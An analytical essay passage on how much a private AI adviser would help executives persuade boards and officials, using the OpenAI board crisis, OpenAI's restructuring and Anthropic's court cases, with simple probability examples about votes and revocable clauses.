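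An AI adviser would probably have been more useful to the directors than to Altman. The directors gave the public almost no explanation for Altman's dismissal, and Microsoft heard about it only shortly before everyone else. An AI adviser, or a good lawyer, could have asked them beforehand how the staff and Microsoft would respond and whom they needed to persuade first. Altman's strength came mainly from his support among the staff and Microsoft's offer. An adviser might have helped him organize that support faster but could hardly have created it over a weekend.

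### When an adviser would help

The case for a large gain is that officials and directors have little time. An executive with a private model could rehearse a meeting with each of them, work out whom to approach first, and find groups that would support a proposal for different reasons. The model could also draft terms whose effects a busy reader might miss. The condition about special shares in OpenAI's agreement is the kind of clause that is easy to skip but can matter greatly later, though there is no sign that California's lawyers missed it.

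Coalitions don't always help. Anthropic lost in the appeals court despite support from retired military officers, former judges, trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google. In California, Lin cited some of the same kinds of support as evidence that the government's actions had frightened other companies, so allies helped there by supplying facts the court needed.

Collective decisions protect less against persuasion than they seem to if a simple majority is enough. Suppose a proposal needs three votes from five directors, each of whom has a 50% chance of supporting it. If an adviser helps the executive raise each director's chance to 60%, the chance of approval rises from 50% to 68%. If all five must agree, it rises only from 3% to 8%. This assumes the directors decide independently, but in practice they talk to each other, which may expose a weak argument or spread a persuasive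 one.

Approval is harder to win by persuasion when it must come from separate institutions, because each has its own staff and priorities. OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general, both of whom had outside scrutiny or expert help. Anthropic's problem was instead that agreement with one official didn't bind the others.

Clever drafting is also worth less when the other side can reopen the deal. Suppose a favorable clause brings a developer $10m a year for ten years, and after each year there is a 20% chance that the government or board will cancel it. The clause is then worth about $45m on average instead of $100m, ignoring interest. It may be worth even less if the other side feels tricked and cancels more than the clause. A one-time decision, such as permission for a merger, is harder to undo, so an advantage there would last longer.

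An adviser should therefore add most when one busy person has to approve a long, technical document quickly and can't easily reverse the decision, and least when several well-advised bodies review the terms in public over many months. No experiment has tested an AI adviser in either setting, so this is an inference from the cases and the simpler bargaining studies.

The other side may have the same model. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave government partners access. OpenAI's nonprofit has a contractual right to the company's models where it reasonably needs them for its mission, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if the two disagree about what it needs. The nonprofit's directors could try to use that right to get the model that OpenAI's executives use, and check the executives' proposals with it. This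 would work best if the directors who asked for the model did not also sit on the company's board.
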